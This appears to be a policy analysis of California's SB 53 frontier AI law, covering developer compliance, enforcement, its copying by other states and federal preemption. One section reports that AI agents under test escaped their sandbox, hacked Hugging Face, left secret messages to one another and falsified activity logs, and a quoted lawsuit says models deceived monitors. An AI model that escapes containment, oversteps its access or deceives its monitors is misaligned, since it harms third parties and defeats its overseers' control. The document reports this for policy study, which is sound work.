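Among developers, Anthropic tied its documentation most directly to California's SB 53. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), posted 13 days before the law took effect, introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed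 for years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, remains a separate voluntary document.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the document explained how its practices aligned with legal requirements, including California's act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table of contents lists sections on security, model reporting, outside experts and changes to the framework. The company's Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, remains the basis of its approach, so OpenAI may already have had a valid framework during the first five months of the year.

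Anthropic's framework applies to its frontier models generally, and OpenAI uses one document for California and Europe. Neither announcement limits the framework to models sold in California. This matches the theory's prediction for a published framework, but both companies are based in San Francisco, so neither is an example of an out-of-state developer responding to California's law.

| Developer | Main SB 53 duties | Public safety framework before SB 53 | Later document naming SB 53 |
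|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covered | 2023 | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Covered | 2023 | May 2026 |
| Google | Covered | 2024 | Not confirmed |
| Meta | Probably covered | February 2025 | Not confirmed |
| xAI | Probably covered | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Not confirmed |
| Microsoft | Coverage unknown | February 2025 | Not confirmed |
| Amazon | Coverage unknown | February 2025 | Not confirmed |
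| Cohere | Probably not covered | February 2025 | Not confirmed |
| Mistral | Probably not covered | None by February 2025 | Not confirmed |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Coverage unknown | None in METR's 2025 count | Not confirmed |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi | Probably not covered, on published compute | None in METR's 2025 count | Not confirmed |

"Not confirmed" means a company may or may not have such a document. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, none of them Chinese. Zhipu uses the name Z.ai abroad.

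None of these companies can safely be described as subject to SB 53 but having published nothing to comply with it. Google, Meta and xAI each had a public framework before SB 53, and each could comply by keeping its framework current if it covered all ten required subjects. xAI's own revenue might once have been below the law's threshold, but xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, and X's revenue counts too.

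Microsoft and Amazon are the most useful American cases because their headquarters are outside California. Both earn far more than $500 million a year, but neither publishes the training compute of its own models, so outsiders can't tell whether they are frontier developers. They published their frameworks more than seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so those frameworks are not an effect of the act, even if it covers the two companies.

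Transparency reports are even harder to attribute to the law, because developers can use their existing system or model cards (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Anthropic already released detailed system cards with its new models, and Amazon published an assessment of its Nova Premier model under its own framework in 2025. OpenAI released a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

Google and xAI began publishing these reports sooner. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. xAI took six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4 that summer. In November 2025, both companies published cards on the day they launched their next major models, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, which would require reports no later than launch starting in January. The EU's code, which Google had signed in full and xAI in part, also asks for a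 report by launch, but to European regulators. Critics had also complained loudly about the late cards, so the change has at least three plausible causes.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The coding model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, that rating triggered special protections against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

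OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra protections only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

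The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

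The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If it sued OpenAI, a judge would have to interpret a rule that the company wrote. SB 53 makes an exception for statements about compliance that are reasonable and made in good faith, which would help OpenAI defend what it told the public. The exception doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework, but a judge may hesitate to fine a company for choosing one of two readings of an unclear sentence.

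Before California's SB 53 took effect in 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a consumer protection claim. Now it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and outsiders can point to a specific promise. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less or write more vaguely. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the act's floor low because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

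### Hugging Face and the incident reports

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. They broke out through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the attack first and, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

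In the state's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson added that the act was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but less certain view in July. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injury or enormous damage, and nobody was hurt. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, and it has several elements:

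- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, since the agents had bypassed their restrictions, but nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to produce it. The agents were in an evaluation, but one designed to test hacking on set tasks, so Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this element.
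- The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. This looked hardest to satisfy, because the attack was a long way from killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

Later findings strengthen the case on deception. In late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, outside investigators from METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The third element remains a serious obstacle, but it is a matter of judgment. A model's ability to break out of its sandbox, recruit other agents and attack a company without human direction is at least some evidence of the autonomous cyberattacks the act describes. Cal OES could reasonably decide the other way on a similar incident.

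California has not published a count of the reports it has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents and developers can file their internal-risk summaries, but gives no totals. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents.

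Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". ARI, an advocacy group, had argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without a systematic way to verify compliance, the state would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

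The Hugging Face case roughly followed that pattern. The public learned the details from Hugging Face, from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI chose to admit. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited those investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. It also reports that the investigators agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or response. A mandatory report might not have revealed more because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the state acts require little beyond an incident's date and a short summary.

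After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to broaden SB 53, an act it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* would make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, which closely describes the attack.

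### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. He claims the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta had already served the company with an investigative subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times and in October according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

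News accounts describe two claims and mention none under SB 53. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state could in principle still use a breach of SB 53 to support the first claim.

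The complaint also contains an allegation that appears to conflict with Cal OES's view of SB 53. In a passage quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wrote that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The act's fourth kind of incident centers on deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. Both offices could still be right if the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

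Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents in testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The company said it had investigated openly and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

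The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI's two named entities would owe up to $200,000 each, far less than the maximum for one breach of SB 53. A court might instead count every misleading statement, which could produce a much larger total. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. Changes to its practices could affect users everywhere, because OpenAI tests a model once for all its markets.

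If California won, it could change a global developer's conduct, but it would be relying on the developer's presence in San Francisco and on laws much older than SB 53. States with no frontier AI act are using similar laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking.

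### Seoul, Brussels and Sacramento

Most of the frameworks stem from a commitment that predates SB 53. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 published theirs that month. Naver, in South Korea, had done so in 2024. Cohere, G42 and Naver had little reason to prepare for a California law that didn't yet exist and would probably not cover them.

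Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports the group's finding that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not delivered everything they had promised. Mistral signed in Seoul but was still missing from METR's list of published policies in 2025, which suggests that voluntary commitments alone have limited effect.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is the other main rival. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, whose duties for the most capable models began that August. Signatories that develop those models agree to write a safety framework, report on each model and notify regulators of serious incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

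| Practice | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published by February 2025 | Given to regulators; public summary where needed | Published from January 2026 |
| Report on each new model | General promise of openness | Given to regulators; public summary where needed | Published by launch |
| Reasons for changing the framework | No specific duty | Recorded for regulators | Published within 30 days |
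| Summaries of internal-use risks | None | No separate schedule | Sent to the state, normally every three months |
| Penalty | None | Possible fines under the AI Act, from August 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |

OpenAI's new framework could be a response to either law, because it names both. Anthropic's is more likely a response to SB 53, because it came out just before the California deadline and the announcement presented it as the response to that act. SB 53 probably explains why Anthropic published the document in this form and at that time, but it explains much less of the content.

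The quarterly summaries are more likely to be a change that only SB 53 explains, since neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code calls for them quarterly. But they are confidential, so the public can't check whether Microsoft or Amazon has sent any. A company outside California would provide better public evidence of SB 53's effect if it published its reasons for a framework change within 30 days, especially if it had never done so before. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 requires such an explanation for a "material modification" but doesn't define the term, so a company can decide that many edits are too small to explain.

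Both San Francisco companies now keep their legal compliance document separate from a voluntary policy that goes further than the law requires. SB 53 gives them a reason to do this, because it penalises large developers for breaking their own frontier AI frameworks, and a promise made only in a voluntary policy is less likely to count as part of that framework. Neither company gives this as its reason, and the EU's requirements may also have encouraged the separation.

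Keeping a separate voluntary policy alongside the compliance framework weakens one of the act's expected benefits. Anthropic wrote that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition increased. It should do that for the compliance framework, because a company must publish its reasons for any material change, but it may not for the more ambitious voluntary policy. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

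### Chinese laboratories

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi have probably had no obligations under SB 53, judging by the compute figures they had published by early 2026. They would therefore not be defying the act if they had not published the framework it requires. Whether Alibaba and ByteDance have had obligations is less certain because they disclose too little about their largest closed models. The timing and content of any safety work these companies publish could still suggest that they are copying the act voluntarily.

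Much of what developers have done predates the laws. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but, like Mistral, was not on METR's list the following year. In December 2024, nine months before Newsom signed SB 53, a group of 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, maintain safety teams and be more open about risks.

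Chinese law explains much of the testing. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess their security, and many must pass a government review before launch. The technical standard for that review calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95 percent on questions the model should refuse. Most of the risks it lists concern content, such as challenges to the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. A developer can therefore do extensive safety testing to meet Chinese requirements and still have little to report under SB 53's headings on biological weapons or loss of control.

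Chinese institutions have started to examine those dangers too. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds much like those in Western companies' policies. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological risks and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its red lines, though many needed stronger safeguards. This work is closer to what SB 53 requires of developers, but a research institute did it, and the companies have no duty to adopt the framework.

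The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but had not released the results. The company's fullest public account of safety is the report that accompanied its R1 paper in Nature that month.

The Future of Life Institute graded these companies in its December 2025 index, just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu) a D, and Alibaba a D-minus. DeepSeek and Z.ai had both received an F that July, so their grades rose before any state's frontier AI duties applied to anyone. But Meta and xAI also received a D in December, although both had published safety frameworks and faced a much greater risk of enforcement by California's attorney general than the Chinese developers did.

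## How other legislatures copied California's law

SB 53 has had a clearer effect on other legislatures (the de jure effect) than on developers outside California. New York replaced most of its own bill with California's text, and Illinois adopted the same core and added an annual audit requirement.

Similar laws don't prove copying, because two legislatures can take the same rule from a common source. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, but President Biden had already used that number in an October 2023 executive order. Smaller details are better evidence of copying. Earlier drafts put the casualty threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people. California lowered it to 50 in SB 53's final text, and CSIS found the same change later in the New York and Illinois acts and in a pending Massachusetts bill. Nothing about AI makes 50 a more natural number than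 100, so the other states almost certainly took it from California. SB 53 was also the first of the four to list loss of control over a model as a catastrophic risk.

### The veto that led to SB 53

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was much stricter. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have needed to be able to shut a model down completely and to have an outside auditor check their compliance, and a new state board would have overseen the rules. If a model caused deaths or damage, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalties started at about $10 million and $30 million.

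Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object in principle to California acting alone, and thought this might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

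Governor Gavin Newsom asked a working group of academics and policy experts for advice. Computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks, and Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on it. His office presented the bill as turning AI companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that they all competed on the same terms.

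Legislators weakened SB 53 further in early September 2025 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, and some types of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

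SB 53 did not address Newsom's objection about small models. It still covers developers based on training compute, and its revenue test exempts small companies from the main duties. The working group had warned against tests based on a developer's size, naming DeepSeek as the kind of company such tests could miss. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, repeated that warning when they asked for changes to SB 53. Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests that SB 1047's heavy duties had troubled him more than its scope.

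### New York's rewrite

New York's legislators began with their own design. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted developers to do four things: have a safety plan, get an outside review of it, not fire employees who flagged risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState, legislators removed the outside review and the employee protections before the governor made her own changes. Bores's office thought New York labour law already covered most of the whistleblowing. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of the outside review to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

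The bill that passed in June 2025 was still stricter than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model they themselves had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that the legislature then amends it through a second bill, known as a chapter amendment. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul complained that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53. MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened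 to veto the bill otherwise.

The sponsors won back some of their bill. Hochul's proposal required developers to report an incident within 15 days, and only once it was certain that one had occurred. The final act restored the 72-hour deadline and does not require that certainty. Developers must also say how they "handle" each risk, whereas under California's law they must say how they "approach" it. The sponsors also secured the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

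The sponsors of New York's bill lost the ban on releasing dangerous models and the test that identified large developers by their spending on compute instead of their revenue. City & State New York points out that the spending test would have covered companies in countries such as China, where companies generally have lower revenue. By adopting California's revenue test, New York gave up some potential reach over foreign developers, though only over those that spent more than $100 million on compute.

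Whether California raised New York's standard depends on what New York would have enacted without SB 53. SB 53 led New York to adopt a weaker law than the one its legislature had passed. But if Hochul would have vetoed the stronger version, SB 53 gave her a text she was willing to sign. New York Law Journal (2025) judged that the final act went no further in substance than California's, while Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". New York's act is stricter on reporting deadlines and fines for repeat violations, but it is as permissive as California's on the more important question of which models a developer may release.

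### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on California's and New York's laws, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. They took the main duties common to both laws, along with New York's 72-hour deadline and fines, and added the annual audit that both states had dropped. MultiState had predicted in January 2026 that safety advocates would try to add audits to the existing laws.

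TechNet objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgments without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits. Legislators kept the audit requirement but clarified auditors' qualifications, added protections for confidential information and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The House passed the bill 110 to 0.

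The table compares the versions.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, final | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, final | SB 315, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | Annual, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
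| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

California took up AI audits again two months after Pritzker signed SB 315, this time following other states. Mondaq (2026) describes California as the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to create a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, directs a state agency to set rules on these organisations' qualifications and independence. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the bill in California, and they must keep their records for at least ten years.

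According to Mondaq's summary, neither bill requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The bills could still affect the audits Illinois requires, because OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco and an auditor who examines them there might need to register. California would then set some of the rules for that auditor.

### Whether regulated companies became allies

Vogel expected companies that had already paid to comply with a strict rule to want their competitors to follow it too. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly behaved this way, while Google, Meta and the venture investors mostly have not.

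OpenAI changed its position the most. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists it among the opponents of SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that on 11 August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In December 2025, after SB 53 had become law, OpenAI spoke favourably of New York's act. In 2026 it supported SB 315, including its provisions on audits.

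Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's original bill as too broad. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, though it said it would have preferred federal rules. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. In a letter to legislators, Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety work and disclosures. It also welcomed New York's final act in December 2025, backed SB 315 in Illinois and sent representatives to that bill's signing in July 2026.

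Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Neither is listed by name as a registered supporter or opponent of SB 53, but both belong to TechNet, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In August 2025, Meta launched a California political fund to support candidates friendly to the industry. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it a positive step. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a fierce tech lobby against Illinois's SB 315 that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

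The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047, arguing that its liability rules would hurt start-ups. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, backed a new political fund called Leading the Future. That November the fund chose its first target, Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI praised the act the following month.

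Vogel's carmakers wanted to burden local rivals that had never met the stricter standard. That motive is weaker here, because SB 53 already binds the largest American developers and Illinois has no frontier developers of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI may instead want a law they can accept to become the national standard, and Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said he hoped that other states and the federal government would build on Illinois's law. The companies may also want this to happen before a state passes something like SB 1047. But both accepted an audit that California didn't require, so they weren't only trying to keep the rules light. Both already worked with outside evaluators, so an audit should be easier for them than for a competitor that doesn't.

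Safety advocates also spread the text from state to state. The Secure AI Project, a non-profit that co-sponsored SB 53, supported the audit requirement in Illinois and asked for some of the late amendments there. Its alliance with Anthropic resembles the coalitions of campaigners and companies that Vogel and Kagan described.

### The bill that failed in Utah

New York and Illinois both have Democratic governors and legislatures. Utah would have been the first Republican state to copy the core of SB 53 if it had passed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, introduced the bill for the 2026 session. It used California's compute and revenue thresholds and placed the heaviest duties on large developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

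Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to Utah's AI office within 15 days, the same deadline as California's. Fiefia's additions would have required a child protection plan from any large developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors, and would have let whistleblowers sue.

Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

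The letter probably mattered, since Republican legislators had more reason to listen to a Republican White House than Democrats in New York or Illinois did. But bills fail for many reasons, and HB 286's additions gave opponents more to dislike than a plain copy would have. Still, the word "unfixable" suggests that the White House objected to more than the details. Utah accounts for only about 1 percent of the American economy, so its law would have added little market leverage, but it would have had political value by showing that the text could pass in a Republican state.

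On 23 June, Fiefia defeated Dan McCay, a sitting senator, in a Republican primary for the state Senate with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he is now senator-elect. He could reintroduce the bill in 2027 in the Senate, where it died, but at the end of November it was still unclear whether he would. He also co-chairs a national AI task force of state lawmakers with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. He told Pluribus News in October 2025 that lawmakers were "coming together" because of concern about a patchwork of state laws.

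### Similar rules in other countries

Some foreign rules resemble SB 53 but are not copies of it. The EU's code of practice came out two months before Newsom signed the act, so it cannot be based on the final law. Like SB 53, South Korea's AI law uses 10^26 operations as a threshold for safety duties, but the country's parliament passed the main act in December 2024, and the number was already in Biden's executive order.

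CSIS attributes the similarities to simultaneous drafting in several places, involving many of the same people. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the code and the California working group's report. The companies that lobbied legislators were also largely the same. CSIS doesn't think the EU exported its model to the United States, and regards Biden's executive order as the first internationally influential document on the subject.

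Copying would show in a law's specific provisions, as it did in New York. A foreign law that combined the 50-person threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the 15-day deadline would be strong evidence of copying. The EU rules, by contrast, have a lower compute threshold and cover broader harms, including violations of fundamental rights. Lehane's proposal to accept the EU code in place of California's rules would have extended the EU's influence to California, but SB 53 lets the state recognise only federal rules as equivalent.

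### A weak standard or a cheap one

Critics can argue that SB 53 spread because it requires so little. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which the final SB 53 became a benchmark and the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it. It sees the measures these laws share as the minimum that the various parties could accept. Those measures may not be enough. CSIS cites a review by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the best company scored only 34 percent for risk management maturity. Michigan's HB 4668, which CSIS lists among the bills still in progress in June 2026, would select developers by their compute spending, apparently to reach companies like DeepSeek. CSIS expects that the bill may lose such features as it advances.

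Copying also spreads mistakes. Late amendments to SB 53 limited some reportable incidents to those causing actual harm, and California later decided that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that Illinois's law closely follows the definitions in the other two laws, so a similar attack might go unreported in all three states, and each state would now need its own bill to close the gap.

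The counterargument is that laws with a common text cost much less to follow. Crowell & Moring calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", although Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. If a first framework costs $3 million a year, as in the earlier examples, and adapting it to each similar law adds $200,000, compliance in three states would cost $3.4 million a year. If each state demanded its own tests and thresholds, the cost could approach $9 million a year.

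The low extra cost of complying with each copied law matters most to a developer based elsewhere that is still deciding whether to comply. Each state that copies the law puts more of the developer's sales at risk and gives another attorney general power to sue, while compliance costs barely rise. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states represent about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That is well above their share of the economy, which is a quarter, and the basis for the estimate is unclear. Copying strengthens the financial case for compliance for a company in Paris with paying customers in all three states, but further copies add little pressure on a laboratory that only gives away its model weights.

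States can strengthen the text they share, as Illinois did by adding an audit requirement. But no state has revived the ban on releasing dangerous models, the part of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act that would have restricted developers most.

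## Federal attempts to displace state frontier AI laws

Congress could override all three state acts with one statute, and it could give federal officials powers over foreign developers that no state has. By the end of November 2026 it had done neither. President Donald Trump had told his administration to fight state AI laws, and members of both parties had drafted bills to replace them. But SB 53 was still in force, and the first duties under the New York and Illinois acts were due to begin on 1 January 2027.

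### What it takes to override a state law

Federal law prevails over state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and courts recognise three forms of preemption, including express and conflict preemption. In express preemption, a statute explicitly bars state rules, as the Clean Air Act barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. Conflict preemption applies without such a ban if a company can't obey both the state and federal laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, as Massachusetts's purchasing rule on Burma did.

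In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so completely that courts conclude it left the states no room. The Supreme Court held in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983) that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety. The Court still let California halt new reactors because the state's reason was economic.

Each form requires a valid federal law, such as a statute or an agency rule authorized by Congress. An executive order alone is an instruction to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not override Texas's criminal procedure, even though an international court had ruled against the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, as writing that the president has no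 authority "to 'eliminate' state laws".

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. Published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, that some state laws force ideological bias into AI models, and that some regulate beyond the state's borders. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" laws and those it thought the task force should challenge.

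The order names only Colorado's AI Act. When it was issued, SB 53 had been law for ten weeks and the RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature. Both could still fall under the Commerce Department's review, which had to cover laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Broadband Breakfast's accounts of the preemption fight from late November 2026 don't mention a federal list that includes SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Even if the department had listed them, they would have remained enforceable until a court or Congress acted.

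The order also denies states with onerous AI laws access to leftover funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. Agencies must also consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law. California's entire BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, less than 1 percent of one year's state budget, and the order threatens only what remains after construction. The condition is also open to challenge, because Congress controls federal spending. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without Congress's authorisation.

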